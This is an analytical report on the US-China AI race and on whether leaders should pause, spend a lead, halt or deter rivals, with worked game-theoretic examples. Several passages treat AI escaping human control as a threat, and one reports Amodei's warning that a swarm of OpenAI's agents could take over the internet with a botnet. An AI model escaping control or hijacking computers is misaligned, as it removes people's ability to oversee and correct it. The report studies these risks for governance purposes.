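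People use the race to justify both imposing risks on others and giving up on agreements. But evidence that Chinese companies are moving fast doesn't establish that the United States would gain by moving faster. The comparison between superintelligence and a Trojan horse is imperfect, because soldiers hidden in a horse would attack only the city that took it in, whereas an AI that escaped control in one country could endanger every other. A country that refuses to build superintelligence may therefore still suffer from someone else's.

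Grace's earlier comparison, in a 2023 article for Time, fits this better. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person is tempted to sprint because he thinks he would be more careful than Bob, who might sprint anyway. If the ice breaks, everyone falls in. Moving slowly is clearly best if the others do the same. If Bob is already running, the best choice depends on how much each extra runner weakens the ice.

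### Is slowing down realistic?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that countries hold back valuable technologies all the time. She is responding to the many people who reject slowing down because they think it can't be done. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists working with recombinant DNA organized their own moratorium and then adopted research guidelines.

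Coordination does not always require a treaty. Countries largely avoid editing the genes of human embryos even though they have no explicit agreement against it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Similar worries can lead to similar rules in different places. If enough people came to believe that a certain kind of AI would probably kill its makers, most of them would not want to build it, and the main task would be to spread good information.

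These examples disprove the idea that valuable technologies are unstoppable, but they are weaker evidence about AI because few of them involved the prospect of military dominance over rival countries. Restraint has a less encouraging record where military advantage was at stake. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program for years despite a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective means of verification. The strep A case also shows that excessive caution can lead to deaths.

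Grace's best point may be that a rule could prevent a catastrophe even if it stops only half of the dangerous projects, or delays them all by only a year. She suspects that people treat temporary delays, and rules that can't stop every dangerous project, as worthless.

### If a rival builds the same system later

The obvious objection is that partial restraint changes who builds the dangerous system and when, but not whether anyone builds it. Defenders of restraint have several replies, which apply differently to companies and states.

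One argument for partial restraint is that fewer developers means fewer chances of disaster. If three developers each build a system with an independent 20 percent risk of disaster, the total risk is about 49 percent. If one drops out, it falls to 36 percent. This holds whether a company or a state shows restraint, but only if the risks are independent. If all three systems would fail because of the same flaw in current methods, removing one doesn't reduce the risk. The benefit also shrinks if a company holds back and its researchers and customers move to competitors. A state that slows all its companies avoids most of that movement, at least within its borders.

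Restraint by the leader also gives everyone more time. If the leader stops completely and the others continue at the same speed, the most advanced systems arrive later by the length of its lead. By Amodei's estimates of those leads, the delay would rarely exceed a few months if one American company stopped, or 6 to 12 months if the United States slowed all its companies. If only the company in second place stops, there is almost no delay, because the leader keeps going.

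How the company uses its researchers may matter more. Carlsmith points out that a developer that drops out can still do safety research for everyone. Grace uses a simple model to give an example in which this is the best choice, even against a rival that puts all its effort into speed. Grace assumes that an unsafe AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and that half of the developer's safety work also helps its rival. If the developer puts everything into safety, the rival is sure to win, but its system is halfway to being safe, which reduces the chance of doom to about 3.5 percent.

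In her example, giving up the race is still the better choice even after counting the chance that the rival would use a safe AGI badly. But she stresses that such results depend heavily on the numbers. If the rival could use only a tenth of your safety work, the chance of doom would fall only to 6.3 percent. Sharing safety work is therefore a good response for a company whose competitors use similar methods and read its research. It also works between states if they let their researchers cooperate. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to limit AI development fail, because whoever came first would be more likely to know how to control the result.

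The argument about pressure depends on rivals changing their behavior. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a country's restraint to make its opponent less likely to race. They are more confident that restraint would change how the opponent sees its incentives than that it would change the incentives themselves. Rendall and colleagues doubt that both powers are already committed to a race. They cite Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that even the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in one.

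This reply is much weaker when applied to a company. Beijing has little reason to relax if one American company pauses while its American competitors carry on. Those competitors may see the pause as an opportunity, since it makes first place easier to win. As Grace notes in Time, it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it can matter a lot to the researchers and investors involved. A pause won't slow a company that wants to win, though it can ease the pressure on companies that were only trying to keep up.

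Restraint can also be a signal. Carlsmith thinks that if the rivals are in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, cooperation becomes more likely the more credibly each side shows that it is willing. A company that pauses can send a useful signal to its competitors, the public and its own government, since a pause that hurts its business suggests that it believes its own warnings. But it can't promise that its country will hold back. Only a government can make that promise to another government and open the country's data centers to inspection.

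The signal could also come from China. Grace points out that if only the fear of China surging ahead keeps the United States from restraining its developers, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger by proposing a mutual slowdown. On that assumption, the United States would accept.

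## Positions between the two: spending a lead, halting completely, deterring rivals

Many people think AI development is dangerously fast but that a unilateral pause could make matters worse. Some of them want the leader to build up an advantage and use it for safety work when the danger is greatest. Others want every country to stop together, because they expect anything less to fail. A third proposal is deterrence, with each country ready to sabotage a rival that tries to dominate the rest.

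### Saving a lead for when it matters most

A leader has slack if it can slow down for a while without rivals overtaking it. It can use each month of slack only once. If it pauses while AI systems are still too weak to be dangerous, it will have less time for safety work when they are strong enough to escape control. Two evenly matched countries might then build such systems with no time to spare, and either would find it hard to stop. An early pause by the United States alone could therefore raise total risk, even from the perspective of someone who doesn't care which country wins.

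Someone who holds this view can still support joint restraint, just as a person can favor treaties that cut nuclear arsenals but oppose NATO scrapping its weapons while Russia and China keep theirs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is eight months ahead. A month of safety work lowers total risk by 1 percentage point now, but by 4 points once AI systems are close to the dangerous level. The leader can save its whole lead for that period or spend six months of it now.

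| Leader's choice | Months of pause now | Months of pause later | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the whole lead | 0 | 8 | 32 points |
| Pause now, and the rival keeps its speed | 6 | 2 | 14 points |
| Pause now, and the rival slows to half speed | 6 | 5 | 26 points |

The rival might slow down, as in the last row, because it has less to copy. The six-month pause then shortens the lead by only three months. Saving the lead is still better in this example, because each month of lead lowers risk by 2 points if spent now and 4 points if spent later. If a month of safety work now lowered risk by 3 points, pausing now would be better.

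ChinaTalk gives some reason to think that an early slowdown would set the United States back relatively little. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. It expects limits on American companies' computing power to remove a chunk of the US lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so even a large cut in computing power causes a fairly short delay. For example, a company whose computing power quadruples every year would be set back only six months by giving up half of it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might be able to regulate its companies without an agreement with China.

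That weakens the slack argument without refuting it, since the gap would still shrink. Followers may also depend less on the leader as they improve. If so, a pause would slow them most early on, when slowing them matters least. But a rival under less pressure might pause too. If it raced past the leader instead, it would gain slack of its own, which would reduce the risk if the rival were willing to use that slack.

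A bigger difficulty is knowing when to spend the lead. A leader that always expects a more useful moment will never spend it, and may lose it to theft or a rival's breakthrough. Experts have disagreed about the timing. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to be useful, but Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote that year that researchers could already learn a huge amount from them.

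### Karnofsky's worries about a partial pause

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at 10 to 90 percent if developers stayed on their current course and soon built very powerful AI. If the decision were his, the world would pause work on more capable general AI and on the hardware and algorithms needed for it. He thought decades of pauses, separated by small advances, might be appropriate. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

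He was much less sure about campaigning for a pause, because the campaign might produce only part of what he wanted. He described several ways this could go wrong:

- Some countries pause, and many researchers move to countries that don't.
- A temporary ban covers large training runs but not better algorithms, improvements to existing models or the production of chips.
- Weak rules work as an honor system, so the people most worried about AI stop building it and the least worried race ahead.
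- Governments pass no rules at all, or restrict the release of models but not their training, with the same effect on who builds them.

A temporary ban would create an overhang. If available computing power doubled every year during a two-year ban, a developer's first training run after the ban could be four times as large as its last one before it. Karnofsky feared that progress after such a ban could be much faster than without one, and the international race more intense. People might also decide that the campaigners had raised a false alarm.

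But he thought one kind of partial pause would probably be good, a United States law against training runs larger than those behind the best existing models. The law would need broad public support and would have to be intended to last until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks. He would favor it even if there were no progress yet on international enforcement, enforcement at home was weak at first, and chips and algorithms kept improving. But he would oppose a pause based on executive orders that the next president would probably overturn.

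Both pauses would apply in only one country and would not cover chips or algorithms. Of the two, the law would be more likely to last, and it would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. Karnofsky said he had very low confidence in this judgment. Still, his position is more favorable to unilateral restraint than the slack argument is, because he thought a strong signal could be worth losing ground to other countries.

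Karnofsky's preferred compromise was a conditional pause. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company commits to stop if its models become dangerous before it has adequate safeguards. People who think the danger is far off can accept such a policy because they don't expect to have to stop soon. A conditional pause also saves the lead until there is evidence that the lead is needed. He thought governments would still need to regulate, and that their rules should almost certainly be stricter than companies' own.

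### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

By September 2026, Amodei believed it was time to slow down. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that OpenAI's agents had formed in July could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In the first step of Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would inspect how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, and would report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This step needs government support because competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. But Amodei also wanted companies to begin setting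 standards voluntarily, because AI is advancing faster than legislatures can act, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The third step, coordination with China, has four levels. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, describes them as rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In his follow-up essay, Amodei included such a limit among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and pacing. He still called a general pause infeasible, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

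According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Amodei also asked for restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation.

Amodei's plan depends heavily on these requests. He hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, but he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even if US companies spent all of it, they would gain only the low end of the time he hopes for. The plan therefore requires a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown, and he is trying to get both.

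### Can a leader widen its lead and ask its rival to slow down?

In principle, both sides can slow down while the gap between them grows. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and work at 75 percent of their former speed for a year, while a chip shortage holds Chinese developers to 50 percent. Measured at the old speed, the Americans make nine months of progress and the Chinese make six, so the gap grows from six months to nine.

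Amodei wants the United States to seek agreements with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the two governments' new hotline for reporting AI incidents. According to Carlsmith's summary, Amodei proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies use both rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a global system for governing AI. On this reasoning, the two policies could support each other, because a larger lead gives the coalition more to offer or withhold.

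Sinha objects that Amodei is asking the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. He draws on a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. Sinha thinks Amodei assumes this outcome and wants to stop the sprint by cutting off chips. He says that in the model, greater fear of a catastrophe ends the follower's sprint, not fewer chips. He also complains that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips but only one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing, although sharing it could do more to change China's view of the danger.

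Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a "closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

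Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency, for warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when China has it. This is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they kept it.

The stag hunt from the start of the report separates two effects of export controls. Suppose the controls lead China to expect that a joint slowdown would keep it permanently in second place, and this lowers the value China places on mutual restraint from 6 to 3.5. China would then prefer to race, which is worth 4 if the United States holds back. But a shortage of chips also makes racing less likely to succeed. If the shortage lowers China's payoff for racing from 4 to 3, China prefers restraint again. Whether export controls help or hurt therefore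 depends on how much they reduce China's chances in a race and how unfair they make an agreement look.

The answer probably depends on the level of Amodei's plan. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons leaves the two countries' relative position almost unchanged, so China could accept it while still resenting the chip controls. A full pause would freeze the American lead, so China would have good reason to ask for chips or some other concession in return.

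How a leader gets ahead also matters. Export controls widen a lead by slowing the rival, whereas a leader that speeds up its own work brings the danger closer and gives others something to copy. Amodei says a leading company can do more to pull others toward good safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is encouraging other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that the safety gains don't justify the race because even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate.

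### Halting completely

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for more than two decades, think it hardly matters who is ahead. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, however careful its makers are.

If they are right, partial restraint loses most of its benefit. In the earlier example, total risk fell by about 13 percentage points when one of three developers dropped out. If each system instead carries an independent 95 percent risk, total risk falls only from 99.99 to 99.75 percent. Spending a lead doesn't help much either if the safety problem would take decades to solve, because a few more months of research would still end with a system that nobody can control.

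They can still see some value in partial measures. Yudkowsky wrote in Time that the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter would be better than none, but he didn't sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little to prevent extinction.

In 2025, Aaron Scher and others at the institute drafted an international treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to deal with its dangers. The treaty would limit the size of training runs, track the chips they require and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. It would mean giving up the American lead and some of the benefits of more capable AI, and inspections could expose sensitive information. Authoritarian governments might abuse the powers it creates, though the drafters think that risk is greater on the present course.

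The drafters don't expect countries to adopt the whole treaty at once, so they describe how to reach it in stages. An early stage would be a form of partial restraint, but they regard it as a step toward a complete halt, not a substitute for one. Its value therefore depends on whether the later stages follow. If they don't, the early measures could leave the world with the kind of partial pause that worried Karnofsky. His ideal was similar to the institute's, and they differ mainly on what to ask for when that ideal looks out of reach.

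Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that a halt is unrealistic by citing the Second World War. Carlsmith reports that the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million personnel and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars. The comparison shows how much countries can do when they feel threatened. But the Allies were fighting enemies they could see, whereas a halt would require rivals to cooperate against a danger that some of them doubt.

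Carlsmith also thinks it would be hard to keep a halt in place for decades, because many actors could build dangerous AI, new political leaders could withdraw from the agreement, and it is difficult to verify that nobody is working on better algorithms. If a halt is likely to end eventually, he thinks its main purpose should be research on making real AI systems safe, which a strict ban could prevent. He also expects countries to be less willing to sign an agreement without a serious plan for resuming development. But he accepts that a simple worldwide ban might be worth having at first if anything more refined proved too complicated.

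### Deterring rivals through sabotage

Countries might also restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a system modeled loosely on nuclear deterrence. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might first hack the computers used for training and, if that failed, bomb the data centers. A country that expected this response would have little reason to try.

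Deterrence works only if rivals can detect the leader's project in time, can damage it badly enough, and would rather risk a war than let it succeed. The leader must also believe all this. Much depends on the chance that sabotage works, as an example with invented payoffs shows. Suppose the leader gains 100 if it achieves dominance and loses 50 if sabotage wrecks its project. The rival loses 100 if the leader dominates it, and loses 30 by attacking because of the danger of war.

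| Chance that sabotage works | Would the rival attack? | Would the leader go ahead? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 67% | Yes | No | Deterrence holds |
| 30–67% | Yes | Yes | The rival attacks, and war may follow |
| Below 30% | No | Yes | The leader dominates |

The rival attacks if the expected benefit is greater than 30, which requires at least a 30 percent chance of success. The leader goes ahead even when it expects an attack if sabotage has less than about a 67 percent chance of working, because the possible gain then outweighs the possible loss.

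Carlsmith calls this kind of deterrence "dangerously unstable", partly because it works only while countries can't defend their AI projects against sabotage. For example, a leader that gradually improves its defenses moves the world from deterrence to conflict before it becomes safe from attack. A rival that sees this coming may attack while it still can. Carlsmith suggests that cooperating countries could deliberately build their data centers to be vulnerable to attack, in case cooperation breaks down. Deterrence also has one serious advantage in his view, since it could develop out of existing rivalries without a central authority to impose it.

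Deterrence conflicts with the strategy of spending a lead. Amodei wants companies to protect their models better against theft. But stronger security could make it harder for rivals to see what a company is building or to stop it, and deterrence requires that rivals can do both.

Deterring bids for dominance limits how far ahead one country can get, but not how fast they all move. Two countries that stay level could still race to build systems that neither can control. Deterrence could prevent this only if they were willing to sabotage a reckless project even when it gave its owner no advantage. They would do that only if they took loss of control seriously, in which case they might also be willing to negotiate.

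The three positions give different advice on what to do before and after a warning sign, such as an AI system that escapes control or visibly and rapidly improves itself. Amodei treats the July swarm as a warning that has already come. The proposals mostly advise the leader, so some of the table's advice to followers is inferred from the proposals' reasoning.

| Position | Advice to the leader | Advice to a follower | Before a warning sign | After a warning sign |
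|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend a lead | Stay ahead, and slow down by no more than the lead | Agree to safety limits that don't depend on who is ahead | Save the lead and set conditions for a pause | Slow down and use the time for safety work |
| Halt completely | Give up the lead in return for a halt that others can verify | Join the halt instead of trying to catch up | Stop now, or build up to a halt in stages | Keep the halt in place until the safety problem is solved |
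| Deter rivals | Don't try to dominate | Watch the leader closely and stay able to sabotage its projects | Make the threat clear and believable | Sabotage the dangerous project if its owner won't stop |

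## Models in which each side chooses how much safety to buy

In the games so far, each developer could either race or hold back. Real developers can also decide how careful to be while they race, for example whether to test a new model for two weeks or two months. In several formal models, each side gains safety by giving up speed. These models show how rivals who all want to avoid a disaster can still run a high risk of one, and how much safety a developer can gain by giving up some or all of its lead.

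### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Many later papers build on its model.

Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum called µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Only the winner's AI matters, as in the column of the opening table where only the first model counts.

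A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution adds only 1 point to a score that mostly depends on skill. If µ is 1, dropping every precaution can make up for almost any lack of skill.

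In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1 and enmity is 1. Losing is then worth nothing, so a team's payoff is its safety level times its chance of winning. If both teams choose total safety, each wins half the time and gets 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its payoff rises to 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety levels.

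They stop when both reach a safety level of 0.5, where each gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A team that then cut its level to 0.4 would get about 0.238, and one that raised it to 0.6 would get about 0.243, so neither gains by changing alone. The chance of disaster is now 50 percent, and each team gets half of what it would have gotten with total safety.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any number of teams, n, that all choose a safety level s:

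1. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gains e from being the winner. The cut therefore brings a benefit of d × s × e/µ.
3. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now faces d more risk. The cut therefore costs d/n.
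4. Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost, which happens when s = µ/(e × n). If that comes to more than 1, they choose total safety.

### The number of teams, their hostility and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if teams know only their own capability | Risk if teams know everyone's capability |
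|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero, and so does a higher µ. More teams usually bring more risk, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take chances in that situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

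Partial restraint can also reduce risk by leaving fewer teams in the race. In the earlier example of three developers, one developer's exit lowered total risk because there were fewer dangerous systems. In this model only one system matters, but the remaining teams become more careful because each has fewer rivals to beat. If teams know nothing about capability, and µ and enmity are both 1, the risk falls from 67 percent with three teams to 50 percent with two.

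With an enmity of 0.5, even the team that leaves a three-team race benefits. Its expected payoff is about 0.44 if it stays. If it leaves and the other two adjust, they choose total safety, and it gets 0.5 from a rival's safe success. With an enmity of 1, it would get nothing by leaving, so it would stay.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has a fair chance of winning without being reckless, so it has more to lose by being reckless than a team that knows it is weak. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, but in some of their results more knowledge reduces it. When two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, learning each other's capabilities as well as their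 own lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent.

### How much safety a lead can pay for

When each side knows the other's capability, the leader can work out the highest safety level it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead of its only rival and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival can overtake it by choosing just under 0.2. The rival's AI would then probably cause a disaster, but even a small chance of winning safely is worth more to the rival than losing. If the leader chooses 0.3, the rival can't overtake it even by dropping every precaution.

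The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6, because the rival would be less desperate to win. This is the simplest form of the strategy of spending a lead on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that insists on being more careful than this. But the model's rules are enough to work out the rival's best reply, again with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1.

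| Leader's safety level | Rival's best reply | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | It can't overtake | Leader | 70% |
| 0.5 | Just under 0.2 | Rival | About 80% |
| 0.6 | Just under 0.3 | Rival | About 70% |
| 1 | Just under 0.7 | Rival | About 30% |

A leader that is slightly more careful than its lead allows makes a disaster more likely, because it loses to a rival that has cut nearly all its precautions. A leader that chooses total safety is certain to lose, but it makes a disaster much less likely because the rival can win without cutting many precautions. The leader should choose total safety if it cares only about total risk, but keep its safety level at 0.3 if it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

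This depends on the rival seeing the leader's caution, expecting it to last and also fearing a disaster. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger would take no precautions. If the leader then took more precautions than its lead allows, disaster would be certain in this model.

### When a close race is more dangerous

If the highest score always wins and everyone knows the scores, the closest races are the most dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how reliably the better performer wins. A state that outperforms its rival by D wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × D)). When D is 0.2, that state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5, and 98 percent if m is 20.

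A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. When the outcome is almost pure luck, both states build as safely as they can. The paper illustrates this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take and was spending heavily to get one sooner. AI may now be closer to a decisive race if more computing power reliably produces better models.

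States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, but states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities made the race safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was higher. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could therefore make two rivals less careful if their reports showed them to be nearly level late in a decisive race.

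The paper's historical cases are illustrations, and at least one can be read another way. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its progress on long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States rapidly built more, and by 1961 it had 40 of these missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this as a race under private information, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes risks. But the Americans also thought they knew the gap was large, which would be a reason to give up in the public-information version of the model.

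In the first of two extensions of the model that bear on earlier arguments, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, somewhat like the column of the opening table in which both models count. Each state then chooses less safety, because part of the benefit goes to a rival that may win. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, safety falls by 45 percent (for example, from 0.6 to 0.33).

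The second extension lets states differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind it more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy is less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. This qualifies the argument for keeping the more careful side in front, because that side takes less care when its rival is careless.

A close race can also be safer than an uneven one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyzes two states that must decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to reduce its danger. If hostility is moderate, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state doesn't deploy the technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the lagging state is fairly close, it deploys the technology despite the danger to try to win. In that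 case, catching up lowers the shared risk because the state no longer needs to take that gamble.

This complicates Anthropic's claim that a longer American lead would relieve the pressure on safety. A lead could do so if it were long enough that China gave up trying to win. But if the two countries were very hostile, a lead that frightened China without making it give up could be more dangerous than no lead at all.

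An experiment with people gives this idea weak support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices increased the player's risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. They were also more likely to choose it right after their opponent did.

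Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed. For example, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people took the risk. The effect of being ahead or behind was barely significant in one full analysis and not significant in another, while the effect of the opponent's last choice was more consistent. The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would behave if one player's mistake could ruin both.

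### When cheaper safety doesn't reduce risk

Reducing how much precautions slow developers down should encourage them to take more, and it does in the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model. If total safety slowed teams half as much, they would cut fewer corners, just as they do when µ is twice as high. With five hostile teams that know nothing about capability, the risk would fall from 80 to 60 percent.

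*Safety Not Guaranteed* shows how this can fail when states choose between versions of a technology. Safety research may make a powerful version just safe enough that a state uses it instead of a weaker, safer one, an effect economists call risk compensation.

In an example with invented numbers, a state can deploy a weak version with a 5 percent risk of disaster or a powerful version with a 30 percent risk. If there is no disaster, the state wins the race 50 percent of the time with the weak version and 80 percent of the time with the powerful one. A disaster counts as a loss of 1, and losing the race counts as a loss of 0.5. The expected loss is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.29, with the weak version and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.37 with the powerful one, so the state chooses the weak one.

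If researchers then halve the powerful version's risk to 15 percent, its expected loss falls to about 0.24 and the state switches to it. The switch triples the risk of disaster, from 5 to 15 percent.

| Risk of the powerful version | Risk the state runs if losing is half as bad as a disaster | Risk the state runs if losing is as bad as a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% (uses the weak version) | 30% (uses the powerful version) |
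| 15% | 15% (uses the powerful version) | 15% (uses the powerful version) |
| 3% | 3% (uses the powerful version) | 3% (uses the powerful version) |

The example leaves out the rival's response, but it shows when safety research can backfire. A desperate state already uses the most dangerous version, so any safety improvement lowers its risk. A more cautious state may respond to a modest improvement by taking more risk, and only a large improvement makes it safer than before.

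Grace's argument for sharing safety work with a rival avoids this problem because it assumes the rival already puts everything into speed and so can't become less cautious. Sharing half-finished methods with a more careful rival could increase risk. A pause could also increase risk if the safety work done during it only makes developers confident enough to build something they would otherwise not have built.

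### When only relative capability counts

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a short version of the argument that relative position decides the outcome. In its model, each country values its own capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's. A country that pauses alone loses security because its rival's capability keeps growing while its own does not. Both countries therefore choose less safety than would be best for them together.

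To see why, suppose ψ is 0.8 and a safety measure reduces a country's capability by 1 unit but also brings it a benefit worth 0.5, such as more reliable products. A country that adopts the measure alone ends up 0.5 worse off. If both countries adopt it, each also gains 0.8 from the other's slowdown and ends up 0.3 better off. But each would do better still if only the other adopted it, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

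The result depends on leaving the risk of a shared catastrophe out of the payoff. Suppose each country's measure also lowers that risk by 1 percentage point, whichever country would have caused the catastrophe.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Gain from adopting, whatever the rival does | Each country's gain if both adopt | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | −0.5 | 0.3 | Neither adopts |
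| 30 | −0.2 | 0.9 | Neither adopts |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.3 | Both adopt |

Once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 50, each country adopts the measure even if its rival doesn't, although the rivalry is unchanged and acting alone still weakens its relative position. The payoff used by Catalini and colleagues leaves out total risk, the consideration that could make restraint worthwhile, so it can't be used to show that relative position matters more. It is a reasonable description of a contest in which the dangers are small or fall mainly on the country that takes the risks.

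But adding a catastrophe doesn't always end the race, as the middle row shows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. For example, if going first is worth −5 to a state and letting its rival go first is worth −10, a state that expects its rival to go will try to go first, although both states would prefer that neither went.

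The paper concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. That is right if a state would go first even when it knew its rival would wait, but such an agreement could work in a stag hunt, where each state prefers to wait if the other does.

### Why these models can't say whether to stop

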